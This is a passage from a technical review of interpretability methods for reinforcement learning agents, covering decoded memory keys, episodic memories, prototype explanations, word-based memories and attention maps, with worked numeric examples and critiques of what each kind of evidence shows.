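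The softmax makes this worse. If no pixel is negative, every cosine similarity is between 0 and 1, and no weight can be more than about 2.7 times another. If the similarities for an action's 20 pictures were all between 0.90 and 0.95, its Q-value would be within about a third of a point of the average stored value, on a scale that spans 50 points. Tiny differences would then decide which action had the highest Q-value. The agent's own dot products are not limited in this way, so even an agent that had memorised every position perfectly could get a low agreement score.

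Finally, the hypothesis could be wrong, and the agent might be responding to ghosts, pellets or some combination that the pictures don't show. The score can't distinguish between these explanations. Blurriness is probably not the whole problem, though, because the deeper variational decoder drew somewhat clearer shapes for Pac-Man and the ghosts but had lower agreement than the plain autoencoder.

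### Do better pictures cost points?

Raising the i-DQN's reconstruction coefficient from 0.05 to 0.5 or 5 improved the pictures but reduced the Ms. Pac-Man score from 6,132 to 3,245 and 3,013, respectively. Annasamy and Sycara describe this as a drop of about 45%, but these scores give drops of 47% and 51%. A likely reason for the drop is that the same 256 numbers have to be used both to reconstruct the image and to choose actions. Squared error counts every pixel equally, so reproducing a large area of maze accurately reduces the error more than recording where a ghost is.

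They also tried the opposite, multiplying the Bellman and distributional coefficients by ten so that reconstruction mattered less. The agent still scored 5,267, but some of its decoded pictures contained no game objects. It could hardly have scored that well without information about those objects, so an object's absence from the picture doesn't show that the embedding lacks information about it.

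The trade-off isn't universal. Guei and colleagues' MuZero scored 4,529 on Ms. Pac-Man with a decoder and 3,733 without one. On Breakout it scored 359 with a decoder and 383 without, and on Pong the scores were almost the same. Varying the decoder's coefficient produced no clear trend in Go or Breakout. These comparisons seem to use one trained model per setting, so the differences may be noise. However, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) also found that a reconstruction loss left MuZero's performance relatively unchanged.

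Results in robotics are also mixed. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a policy trained with a learned model of the environment improved when the model kept its decoder. It also cites LeWorldModel, a system that planned better without a decoder, and suggests that planning may benefit from a more compact representation than policy learning does. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compares six encoders for robot world models and concludes that visual fidelity alone is not enough to choose between them.

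### What reconstruction keeps

An embedding can also be trained only for reconstruction. In *Model-Free Episodic Control*, Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016) built an agent that estimates returns from remembered states whose embeddings are close to the current state's. For one version, they produced the embeddings with the encoder of a variational autoencoder, which they trained on a million frames from an agent acting at random. For another, they multiplied the pixels by a fixed random matrix, which roughly preserves distances between images.

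On four of five Atari games, the choice made little difference. On Frostbite the autoencoder did noticeably worse, perhaps because an agent acting at random doesn't get far enough to see most of the game's screens. The autoencoder did better in a 3D maze environment, where the agent almost never saw exactly the same view twice. Reconstruction can therefore produce useful embeddings even though it doesn't use reward.

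Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, object that such embeddings will include irrelevant details, such as the display of the current score. They trained their own agent's embeddings on returns instead. After 10 million frames, its median score across Atari games was 54.6% of the human level, compared with 45.4% for Model-Free Episodic Control. After 40 million frames, the scores were 83.3% and 61.9%. These results don't directly test the objection, because the version of Model-Free Episodic Control in the comparison used random projections instead of the autoencoder. Echchahed and Castro share the general concern and warn that reconstruction tends to fail when what matters for the task takes up only a small part of the image, as in Ms. Pac-Man.

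Kosova and Croce (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*. They trained two identical encoders on videos of a simulated walking figure, one to reconstruct the frames and the other to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of the video. A linear model recovered the figure's positions and speeds much better from the first encoder, explaining 78% of their variance compared with 47% for the second. But when Kosova and Croce trained models to predict many steps ahead, errors built up more slowly with the second encoder. This was a small study in one environment, and neither encoder trained on reward. Still, it shows that the more decodable of two embeddings isn't better for every purpose.

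*Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) describes MERLIN, an agent that combines reconstruction with a memory for tasks that require remembering things it can no longer see. At each step, MERLIN compresses about 10,000 input numbers into a vector of about 100 and writes that vector to memory. MERLIN is trained so that decoders can recover the image, the agent's speed, its last action and reward, and any written instruction from the vector. Another network uses the vector to predict the return. The policy can read the memory, but the training signal for choosing actions doesn't affect what MERLIN stores.

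MERLIN learned an optimal strategy for a card game in which it had to find matching pairs. Two comparison agents, including one with a similar external memory trained through reward, failed to solve the game. In one game that Wayne and colleagues show, MERLIN read the memory row for a card it had seen earlier and turned that card over one step later to complete a pair.

Wayne and colleagues also varied how much the return prediction counted in training. Lower settings gave cleaner decoded images. Performance was good over a wide range of settings but fell dramatically at both ends. When the setting was very high, the stored vectors became insensitive to inputs other than reward. When it was very low, they became insensitive to reward, so the memories that gave the cleanest images were not the most useful ones.

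Another experiment measured which pixels most affected MERLIN's return prediction. In the normal agent, these were the pixels of the goal object. A second version was trained so that errors in the return prediction couldn't change the stored vector. It also learned to reconstruct what it saw, but its return prediction was not similarly sensitive to the goal.

### Present is not the same as used

Successful decoding shows that a vector contains information, but not that the agent uses it. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the player's position, p, and the displayed score, d. One action has two keys, (2, 5) and (−2, 5). Their dot products with the embedding are 2p + 5d and −2p + 5d. The softmax depends only on the difference between these, which is 4p, so the displayed score has no effect on the weights. A decoder could still turn both keys into pictures that clearly show a score of 5.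 Changing the 5 to a 9 in both keys would change the pictures, but not any weight, Q-value or decision.

All 20 keys of an i-DQN action can shift in the same way, so a single decoded key can contain details that have no effect. The action's weights depend on the differences between its keys, so comparing the decoded images is safer than interpreting one alone. Even then, the decoder may exaggerate some differences and hide others.

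A decoded image can also leave out information the agent uses. Guei and colleagues couldn't clearly decode any moving object from their MuZero agent for Ms. Pac-Man, and couldn't decode the ball from their agent for Breakout. Both agents played well, and it is hard to see how the Breakout agent could have done so without some information about the ball.

It also matters which network produced the vector. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five agents by the quality of reconstructed images and interprets a DQN's blurry ones as a sign of underdeveloped encodings. But the images come from separate autoencoders, which were trained on the frames each agent collected and never received the agents' embeddings. The blur is therefore weak evidence about those embeddings.

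Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give a good example of how to go from decoding information to showing that an agent uses it. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and they decoded its internal state into plans instead of images. For each square of the board, one linear classifier predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. Both did far better than classifiers given only the board, which suggests that the agent had worked out the plans itself.

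Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the classifiers' vectors to the agent's internal state to make it plan the long route. The agent took the long route and solved the level in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed, compared with 28–34% for random vectors of similar size. When they tried to redirect a box, they succeeded in 56–81% of cases, compared with 4–32% for random vectors. These results show that the decoded plans affected what the agent did. Annasamy and Sycara's agreement score doesn't provide this evidence, because it doesn't involve changing the agent's decisions.

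### A stricter test for decoded keys

The i-DQN would allow a stricter test than pixel similarity. What follows is a suggestion, not an experiment that Annasamy and Sycara ran:

1. Use a key itself as the query and note which of the action's 20 keys gets the highest weight. It may not be the same key, because dot products favour longer keys.
2. Decode the key into a picture, and feed the picture to the agent's encoder.
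3. Read the table with the resulting embedding, and check whether the highest weight falls on the same key as in step 1.

If all the keys were equally likely to win, a match would occur by chance about one time in 20. This test uses the agent's own comparison, so it avoids the problem with comparing pixels. If most keys failed, the pictures would be poor renderings of the keys, and the blobs would be weak evidence for anything. If most keys passed, it would seem more likely that the agreement score was low because pixel similarity is a poor measure or because the hypothesis is wrong.

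Passing would still not prove that the blobs matter. Researchers have had a similar debate about language models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one module to describe a model's internal vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that accurate reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the vector. The description could still be wrong about what the vector does.

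*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows how this could happen. A version of the system that received 12 vectors at a time quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from the original text. A module that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 64% of the variance in the vectors, compared with about 80% for the full system. Quotation could therefore account for much of the variance that the description appears to explain, although the paper's other evaluations suggest that this isn't a major problem so far.

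The encoder might recover the key from faint noise in the decoded image that a person would ignore, while the yellow blobs contributed nothing. To check this, researchers could erase the blobs and the noise separately and re-encode each version. If the weight stayed on the same key without the blobs but moved without the noise, the key would not be responding to the blobs. Researchers could also test recorded screens instead of artificial pictures. If the memorisation hypothesis is right, the key for "right, 25" should get a high weight much more often when Pac-Man is at one of its blobs than when Pac-Man is elsewhere.

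## Is a decision easier to trace when memory holds real states, chosen examples or words?

An i-DQN key is hard to read because gradient descent shaped it, and it doesn't have to correspond to any real screen. Other agents store entries that are much easier to read: states the agent has visited, a few example states for each action, or words. But a readable entry may not show how it got into the memory or how the agent gets from it to an action, and tracing a decision requires knowing both.

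### Remembering the best result so far

Model-Free Episodic Control has the simplest memory of these agents. Blundell and colleagues gave it one table per action, each holding up to a million entries in Atari games. At the end of a game, the agent goes back through its moves and writes an entry for each one. The key is the embedding of the state, and the stored value is the return that followed. If the table already contains the state, the agent keeps the higher return.

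To choose a move, the agent looks up the current state in each action's table. If it finds the state, it uses the stored value. If not, it averages the stored values of the 11 nearest keys, with equal weights. It then takes the action with the highest value.

This memory is about as easy to trace as an agent's memory gets. Atari games are deterministic, and each game in these experiments began from one of thirty starting positions, so the agent often returned to states it had seen before. About 60% of state-action pairs in Q*bert had an exact match in memory, compared with 50% in Ms. Pac-Man and 10% in Frostbite. With an exact match, the estimate for that action comes from a single past game. The same screen also gives the same key early and late in training, because the way the agent computes embeddings doesn't change once the memory starts to fill.

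But the stored value is the best return the agent has ever had, which may be far from the return it should expect. If moving right from some state led to a return of 10 nine times and 100 once, the table stores 100. "The agent moved right because it once scored 100 from here" would be an accurate explanation, but a poor reason for moving right in a game that involves chance. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that their rule would make an agent strongly risk-seeking in random environments. They also tried storing returns without keeping the maximum, which worked less well in preliminary experiments.

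How often a lookup finds an exact match also depends on the environment. In 3D mazes, less than 0.1% of lookups did. Nearly every estimate was therefore an average over 50 neighbours, and no single past game accounted for it.

### Neural Episodic Control

Pritzel and colleagues also used one memory per action, but they trained the embeddings on returns. Each memory in Neural Episodic Control holds up to 500,000 entries, and a decision works like this:

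1. The encoder, which has the same design as a DQN's, turns the screen into an embedding h.
2. For each action, the agent finds the 50 keys nearest to h, using a fast approximate search.
3. Each of these keys hᵢ gets a score of 1 / (‖h − hᵢ‖² + 0.001), where ‖h − hᵢ‖² is its squared distance from h. Dividing each score by their total gives the attention weights.
4. The Q-value is the weighted sum of the stored values. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from occasional random moves during training.

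With three neighbours instead of 50, a lookup for one action might look like this:

| Squared distance | Score | Attention weight | Stored value | Weight × stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.90 | 0.74 | 20 | 14.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.49 | 0.19 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.07 | −10 | −0.7 |
| Total | 13.39 | 1 | | 15.0 |

If the nearest key is identical to the embedding h, its score is 1,000 and its weight is above 0.99. A repeated state is therefore almost as easy to trace as in Model-Free Episodic Control. A high weight also means that the key is closer to h than the other keys are, which isn't guaranteed with the i-DQN's dot products.

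Decisions in unfamiliar states are harder to trace. If the squared distances of 50 neighbours are spread evenly between 1 and 1.5, the largest weight is about 2.5% and the smallest about 1.6%, so the explanation is a list of 50 memories with roughly equal influence. Pritzel and colleagues wanted this behaviour. They considered a Gaussian kernel, whose scores fall exponentially with squared distance. With two neighbours at squared distances of 100 and 110, a Gaussian kernel of unit scale would give the nearer one more than 99.99% of the weight, while the kernel they chose gives it 52%. Their choice makes the estimate more robust when nothing in memory is close, but the trace less selective. Because the weights sum to 1 however far away the neighbours are, a reader also needs the distances to tell that a state is unfamiliar.

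In 2017, the main attraction of this design was how fast it learned. After a million frames, or a little under five hours of play, its median score across 57 Atari games was 16.7% of the human level, while DQN's was −0.7%, slightly worse than random play. After 4 million frames, the scores were 36.0% and 2.4%. By 40 million frames, a DQN that trained more often on surprising experiences had overtaken it, with a median of 89.0%. The agent also trained on unclipped rewards, so it had a reason to prefer large ones. In games such as Ms. Pac-Man, it went after the items that make enemies vulnerable and then attacked the enemies, while the other agents mostly collected small rewards.

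### How entries go out of date

Each entry starts as a record of something that happened, but training then adjusts its key and stored value by gradient descent, along with the encoder. A key begins as the embedding of a real screen and moves in whatever direction reduces the prediction error. The same process makes the i-DQN's keys hard to interpret, although here the keys start from real screens.

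The encoder also changes, so old keys come from an earlier version of it. Suppose an early encoder placed screen A at (1, 0). Later, the encoder places A at (0, 1) and an unrelated screen, B, at (1, 0). When the agent sees B, the lookup puts nearly all its weight on the entry for A. Someone who printed the top memory would see A and might look for a resemblance that isn't there. Pritzel and colleagues rely on the encoder changing slowly enough to keep the keys relatively stable. When a memory is full, the agent overwrites the entry that has gone longest without being retrieved as a neighbour. This should clear old keys from regions the encoder no longer uses, but not a misleading key like A's, because the agent keeps retrieving it.

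A researcher could measure this ageing by re-encoding the original screens and counting how many of the 50 neighbours stay the same. But the memory stores only the screens' embeddings. The agent keeps its last 100,000 states for training, but after 10 million frames it has made about 2.5 million decisions, so the screens for 96% of them are gone unless someone saved them separately.

The stored values are also only partly a record of what happened. Neural Episodic Control stores

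Q⁽ᴺ⁾ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁹⁹r₉₉ + γ¹⁰⁰ × (the highest Q-value 100 steps later)

The rewards are real, but the last term is an estimate from another lookup, which γ = 0.99 scales down to 37% of its size. If the real rewards add up to 12 and the later estimate is 50, the stored value is about 30, and 60% of it comes from other memories. Those memories may depend on earlier lookups too, so a single value could draw on 2,500 entries two lookups back. Model-Free Episodic Control avoids this by waiting for the game to end and storing only returns that the agent actually received. Pritzel and colleagues found that mixing real rewards with lookups worked better, so some of the changes that improved the agent's play also made its memories worse records of the returns it received.

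### Asking an episodic memory for an explanation

Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, used a much smaller memory to summarise how an agent solves a task. Their agent combines a neural network with a self-organising map, whose entries are states with stored values. The network's prediction errors control what the map learns, so it fills up with states that the network evaluates badly. For each new state, the agent finds the closest entry and computes

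V = β × stored value + (1 − β) × the network's estimate

The weight β is 1 for an exact match and falls exponentially with distance.

After training the agent, Blakeman and Mareschal ran a test episode and recorded the closest entry, β and the action at each step. They kept only entries with β above 0.5 and, if an entry appeared more than once, only the step with the highest β. This gives a short, ordered list of states and actions. In their grid worlds, where the agent must reach a goal and avoid penalty squares, the list shows a few positions along the route and the move to make at each. Each state is a pair of coordinates, so people can read it without a decoder.

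They tested the lists by giving them to new agents. When a new agent came close enough to a listed state, it could take the listed action and use the stored value. With a list from a fully trained agent, new agents solved both grid worlds in about 250 episodes, much faster than agents without one. Lists from earlier in training also sped up learning, but they typically led to worse final performance.

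As a control, other agents received lists of the same length drawn at random from the memories used in the test episode. In the grid worlds, these agents did only slightly worse than those given the selected lists, so most of the benefit there seems to have come from having some of an expert's states, actions and stored values, no matter which ones. In mountain car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the agents with random lists did much worse, which supports selecting memories by β.

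So the lists can be good instructions, but they are weaker evidence of why the original agent acted as it did, because β measures only the memory's share of the value estimate. If an entry had a β of 0.9 but its stored value matched the network's estimate, removing it would change nothing. The evidence may be weaker still for mountain car, where the continuous actions make a separate policy likely. If the agent had one, the combined estimate V trained that policy but didn't select the actions, so deleting the whole memory before the test episode wouldn't have changed any of them.

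*Agentic Episodic Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) connects memory and action more directly. A large language model describes the current state, and a text encoder turns the description into a key. The encoder is fixed, so encoder updates can't make the keys out of date. Each entry also contains the action with the highest return recorded for that state. If the language model classifies the current state as critical, meaning that the choice of action could substantially change the return, the agent retrieves the single nearest entry and copies its action. Otherwise, a language model chooses the action based on the current state and a map of what the agent has explored.

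Yang and colleagues tested the agent on BabyAI-Text, a set of instruction-following tasks in simulated rooms. After 70,000 frames, it succeeded 95% of the time on a task that involves unlocking a door, compared with 1% for the best baseline, a language model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. On the simpler task of going to a named object, the baseline did better, with 91% against the agent's 84%.

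Swapping memories between tasks lowered the agent's success rate, so what is in the memory affects how well the agent does. When the task was going to an object, success was 83% with the task's own memory and 75% with one from a task about picking objects up. When the task was picking objects up, success fell from 52% with its own memory to 39% with the other task's. The agent also did worse on all three tasks tested when it consulted the same memory at every step, so more retrieval isn't always better.

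In a critical state, the trace is very simple because one entry supplies the action. But the language model selects which states are critical, and the memory can't be used to explain actions in any other state. The description can also include the model's inferences about the state, so two entries might look alike because the model made the same guess about both.

### Choosing a few examples

Nobody can read through half a million memories. Prototype methods reduce the number to a few dozen or fewer, so a person can look at all of them.

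*ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) explains an existing agent by training a second network to imitate it. The imitator learns from 30,000 examples of states and the agent's actions, without access to the agent's internals. It also learns the prototypes, which begin as free vectors. Every 25 epochs, the method replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest real state, so that each can be shown as a real screen. It then merges duplicates, which reduced 350 prototypes to 17 for the first level of Super Mario Bros.

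Each prototype gets a similarity score of exp(−0.05 × distance), which is 1 for a perfect match and 0.61 at a distance of 10. The imitator computes each action's evidence by multiplying each score by a learned weight and adding up the results, then picks the action with the most evidence. Unlike attention weights, the scores don't sum to 1, so a state can resemble several prototypes strongly or none of them.

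Ragodos and colleagues trained the encoder to treat two states as similar, placing them close together, if they occurred at nearly the same time and the agent took the same action in both. A further layer can bring states closer if they call for the same response. A pipe and a hole in the ground can therefore count as similar, because Mario has to jump over both.

The imitator chose the same action as the agent in 93–96% of states across four games. A standard image network trained in the same way reached 95–99%, so using prototypes reduced accuracy only slightly. Because agents often repeat an action for many frames, high agreement is easier to reach than it sounds. Ragodos and colleagues therefore also tested states where the agent had just changed its action. Agreement fell from 95% to 84% in Pong and from 96% to 87% in Seaquest, so the imitator was wrong about three times as often at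 the moments people would most want explained. On the first Mario level, agreement stayed about the same.

Even perfect agreement between the imitator and the agent wouldn't show that the agent uses the same similarities. Ragodos and colleagues trained a bad Mario agent that never jumps and always runs into the first enemy. The most similar prototype was a state near the start of the level with no obstacles. They covered parts of that prototype, found that the similarity score depended mostly on the sky, and concluded that the agent looks only at the sky. But the score comes from the imitator, which can copy an agent that never jumps without detecting enemies, so training gave it little incentive to detect them. The original agent might have detected the enemy and still never learned to jump.

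*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) gets closer to the original agent. Its Prototype-Wrapper Network, or PW-Net, keeps the trained agent's encoder and replaces its last layer with comparisons to example states picked by a person, such as one screen for accelerating and one for turning left. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to scheduling battery and hydrogen storage.

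If d is the distance between the current state and a prototype, the similarity score is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.00001, an exact match scores 11.5, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69 and a squared distance of 10 scores 0.10. Each output is a sum of these scores multiplied by weights that a person sets in advance. The reader can therefore see exactly how much a resemblance to the "accelerate" example adds to acceleration. As with attention weights, though, the score doesn't show which parts of the screen produced the resemblance.

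Kenny and colleagues report that the wrapped agents performed as well as the originals. In their user study, people with PW-Net explanations did better at the task than people with standard explanations or none. They were also better at judging when to trust the agent.

Picking examples by hand takes expertise and is hardly possible when a state is a long list of joint angles and speeds. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) automates this step. The method records a trained agent's embeddings and actions, then trains a small network to group states with the same action and separate states with different actions, while preserving the local shape of the data. The real state nearest to the centre of each group becomes the single prototype for that action, and the rest of the method works like PW-Net.

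Their results include prototypes from a simpler method, k-means clustering:

| Task | Original agent | PW-Net | Vamshi and Yang's prototypes | k-means prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.6 | 220.7 | 220.9 | −1.6 |
| Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 | −19.5 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.3 | 308.3 | 312.1 | −105.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 218.0 | −423.4 |

The k-means column is the most informative for tracing decisions. The encoder and training procedure were the same, but poorly chosen prototypes ruined the agent's performance, so the agent's actions must depend on its prototypes.

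Agents can earn similar rewards and still make different decisions. In Pong, an agent that scores 15.0 isn't choosing the same moves as one that scores 12.1. The prototypes explain the wrapped agent, which is fine if people deploy that one, but they may not explain the original. Continuous actions add another problem, because Vamshi and Yang group states by the size of each action component and ignore its direction. In some tasks, one prototype therefore has to represent pushing a joint hard in either direction.

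In their user study, 50 people predicted whether a car would drive safely in scenes from Car Racing. Half of them saw the prototypes, and half were told only that no explanation was available. The car drove safely in ten ordinary scenes and failed in ten others that had new road types and red obstacles. Both groups rated the ordinary scenes similarly, but the prototype group was better at anticipating the failures.

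This is a real benefit, but the study provides little evidence about its cause. Participants may have noticed that a scene with red obstacles looked nothing like the examples, which is a sensible warning sign but doesn't require knowing how the car makes decisions. A third group shown randomly chosen screens would have revealed whether the choice of examples mattered. Participants also rated how well each prototype represented its action, which is a measure of plausibility. For every action except accelerating, they slightly preferred the prototypes people had picked.

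*This State Looks Like That*, from 2026, builds prototypes into an agent from the start, so there is no separate wrapper that might fail to match the original agent. Each prototype has its own distribution over actions, and the agent mixes these distributions according to similarity. It performs no worse than the standard version. Kenny (2024) replaced example states with concepts that people can name and tested the method on a real self-driving car. The explanations helped the person behind the wheel predict what the car would do.

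### Storing words

A screen can be easy to recognise and still leave open which part of it matters. Words are more specific. Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic HELM*, built an agent whose memory consists of words about what it has seen. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions that gives matching pictures and texts similar embeddings. The memory works as follows:

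1. Before training, CLIP embeds every token in a shared vocabulary, using prompts such as "a screenshot of a" followed by the token.
2. At each step, CLIP embeds the current image, and the agent retrieves the tokens with the most similar embeddings.
3. A pretrained language model reads these tokens along with the earlier ones and compresses them into a vector.
4. The policy chooses an action from this vector and the output of a separate convolutional network that processes the current image.

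CLIP and the language model stay frozen, and only the rest of the agent learns from rewards.

Semantic HELM's memory was most useful in a task where the agent watches a stream of objects and indicates whether it has seen each one before. An episode lasts about 2,000 steps and can require remembering 50 objects. Semantic HELM learned to use its memory within 10 million steps, whereas earlier methods had needed billions. It also clearly beat the other agents that Paischer and colleagues trained.

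In Avalon, a 3D survival game in which the agent hunts, eats and avoids predators, the memory made little difference. Semantic HELM scored an average of 0.155 on a scale where a human scores 1, and an agent with no memory scored 0.146, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The memory contained many sensible words for what was on the screen, but since an agent without memory did about as well, their presence isn't evidence that the policy used them.

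The opposite happened in a small grid world where the agent sees either a ball or a key in the first room, then has to pick the matching object at the end of a corridor. It can't see both places at once. CLIP mostly labelled the ball "miner" and the key "narrow", which would make no sense to a person reading the memory. The agent still solved the task because it only needed the two labels to be different. The policy very probably used these entries, since they were its only internal record of the first room.

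Paischer and colleagues argue that meaningful words matter, because performance dropped sharply when they used a more arbitrary mapping from images to tokens. But the words "miner" and "narrow" suggest that the mapping may only need to give each object its own consistent label.

A readable memory is better at ruling explanations out. The language model receives only the tokens, so if two objects produce identical tokens, the memory can't help the policy tell them apart. Paischer and colleagues found such cases in the recognition task, where CLIP confused objects in low-resolution images, and raising the resolution fixed the problem. Decoded images can't rule information out in this way.

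To show that the policy uses a particular word, a researcher would have to change that word in memory. In the corridor task, they could replace "miner" with "narrow" after the agent leaves the first room. If the agent then went to the key instead of the ball, the stored word would explain its choice. The words would still explain only part of the agent, because the network that processes the current image remains unreadable. Paischer and colleagues tried replacing that network with CLIP, which would have made its features readable too, but the agent performed worse.

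### Does retrieval change what the agent does?

Recent robot agents store experience as written lessons. In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) tested whether such lessons work better in a memory or in the model's weights. The agent is a vision-language model controlling a simulated arm that has to reach a cube. After each attempt, it writes a short summary. At the start of a new attempt, it retrieves summaries from similar situations and adds them to its prompt, along with a picture of each situation.

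Tu then trained copies of the model on this agent's behaviour and ran each version for 100 attempts. Tu had registered the main hypotheses and tests before training. Training on behaviour that included the content of the lessons raised the success rate by 1 percentage point over training on the actions alone. The difference wasn't significant, but the test was too weak to rule out a useful effect. Giving a trained copy access to the memory raised its success rate by 34 points without changing its weights. Tu had not registered this comparison as a main test, but a registered comparison between two differently trained copies showed a gain of 23 points.

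The 34-point comparison is an intervention on the memory as a whole, so it shows that the retrieved material changed how often the agent succeeded, which reading the entries can't show. The original model, without any extra training, also reached 48% with the same memory. On a harder task the gain was only 6 points (95% confidence interval −4.5 to 16.4), so the effect may depend on having enough relevant successes to retrieve.

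Turning the whole memory on or off doesn't show which part of it mattered. A lesson might include written advice to aim further left, while the model mainly reproduces the position shown in the lesson's picture. Swapping the text between lessons while leaving the pictures in place would help separate the effects of the two. Tu's exploratory analysis of the arm's first movements suggests that the copies learned an average correction from training, and that retrieval let them adjust it to the situation. If so, replacing a relevant lesson with an irrelevant one should change the movement.

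### The memories compared

| Memory | What an entry is | Who can read it | What can break the link to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-Free Episodic Control | A visited state and the best return that followed | Anyone with a recording of the game | Without an exact match, the estimate is an average over neighbours |
| Neural Episodic Control | A visited state and an estimated return | Someone who saved the original screens | Keys and encoder change after writing, stored values depend on other lookups, and weight can spread over 50 entries |
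| Blakeman and Mareschal's memory | A state and its stored value | Anyone, if the state is simple or is an image | The network may give the same estimate, or a separate policy may choose the action |
| Agentic Episodic Control | A described state, its best recorded action and the return | Anyone who can read the description | A language model decides when to use the memory and acts without it the rest of the time |
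| ProtoX | A real state that represents an action | Someone who knows the game | The similarity scores belong to an imitator |
| PW-Net and its 2026 successor | An example state picked by a person or an algorithm | Someone who knows the task | The encoder doesn't reveal which features made two states similar |
| Semantic HELM | Words retrieved for an image | Anyone, although the words can be wrong | A language model compresses the words, and the policy may ignore the result |
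| Tu's robot memory | A written lesson with a picture | Anyone | The model may respond to only part of what it retrieves |

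## What do attention maps over the screen show?

People can read Semantic HELM's memory but not the network that processes its current screen. Other agents apply attention to the screen itself, and their weights form a map that can be laid over the game. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) presents an influential agent of this kind. Its maps accurately show which cells of an internal grid the agent read, but a cell can contain information from well outside its own patch of screen.

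### One read of the screen

The agent plays Atari games from colour frames of 210 by 160 pixels. A decision works like this:

1. Convolutional layers reduce the frame to a grid of 27 by 20 cells. A convolutional LSTM, a layer that keeps a memory for each cell and updates it with every frame, then produces 128 numbers per cell.
2. The agent splits these numbers into a key of 8 and a stored value of 120. It appends the same 64 numbers to both. These depend only on the cell's position and never change.
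3. A second LSTM, which chooses the actions, has a state left over from the previous step. A small network turns this state into four queries of 72 numbers each.
4. For each query, the agent takes the dot product with every cell's key and applies a softmax over all 540 cells. This gives four attention maps, each of which sums to 1.
5. For each map, the agent multiplies the stored values by their weights and adds them up, which gives an answer of 184 numbers.
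6. The four answers go to the second LSTM, along with the queries, the last action and the last reward. Its output gives the probability of each action and an estimate of the return.

Before the read, the grid holds 69,120 numbers computed from what the agent has seen. The four answers contain 736 numbers in total, and the current frame can affect the action only through them. Mott and colleagues therefore call the attention a bottleneck. A transformer's residual connections let information bypass a read, but this agent has no such bypass for the current frame.

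The agent needs the 64 fixed numbers because adding up the cells discards their positions. The numbers come from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies across the grid, so each cell has its own combination. If nearly all the weight falls on one cell, the answer includes that cell's combination, which the agent can use to locate the cell.

The queries come from the previous step, so what the agent looks for is fixed before it processes the new frame. The new frame can still change the attention map by changing the keys.

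### "What" and "where"

Each query has two parts, which Mott and colleagues call "what" and "where". The agent compares the 8 "what" numbers with the part of the key computed from the screen, and the 64 "where" numbers with the fixed position numbers. If the "where" numbers are all zero, the query can match a ghost anywhere on the screen, and the answer will include the ghost's position. A query can also pick out a location if its "what" numbers are zero, and the answer will include whatever is there.

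A query can also mix the two. Suppose one is looking for ghosts in the top left corner, and there are only four cells:

| Cell | "What" part | "Where" part | Sum | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost, top left | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.84 |
| Ghost, elsewhere | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.11 |
| Empty, top left | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Empty, elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Mott and colleagues colour their maps red if the "what" part is larger, blue if the "where" part is larger and white if the two are balanced. In Enduro, a racing game, one query scans the horizon for cars and becomes redder once it starts tracking them. Another stays mostly blue and attends to the road ahead of the player.

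The colours are less certain than the weights because they can change when the weights don't. Adding 4 to the "what" part of every cell in the example would turn the whole map red without changing any weight, just as shifting all the keys of an i-DQN action leaves its weights unchanged. Comparing colours within one map is therefore safer than reading a red map as proof that the agent was looking for an object.

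### How well does the agent play?

Across 57 Atari games, the agent's median score was 407% of the human level, compared with 285% for a feedforward network without attention and 45% for the same network with an LSTM. However, the attention agent beat the feedforward network on only 26 games, lost on 26 and tied on 5. It scored 547% on Seaquest, where the feedforward network scored 9%, but 12% on Chopper Command, where the feedforward network scored 5,885%. The baselines also had a deeper convolutional network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. The results do show that an agent can play many games very well through this bottleneck.

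In a more controlled experiment, Mott and colleagues tested the queries by training two variants of the agent. One learned fixed queries, which it used in every state. The other had no queries and weighted cells by the length of their keys. On seven games, the full agent's median was 541%, while both variants had medians of about 275%.

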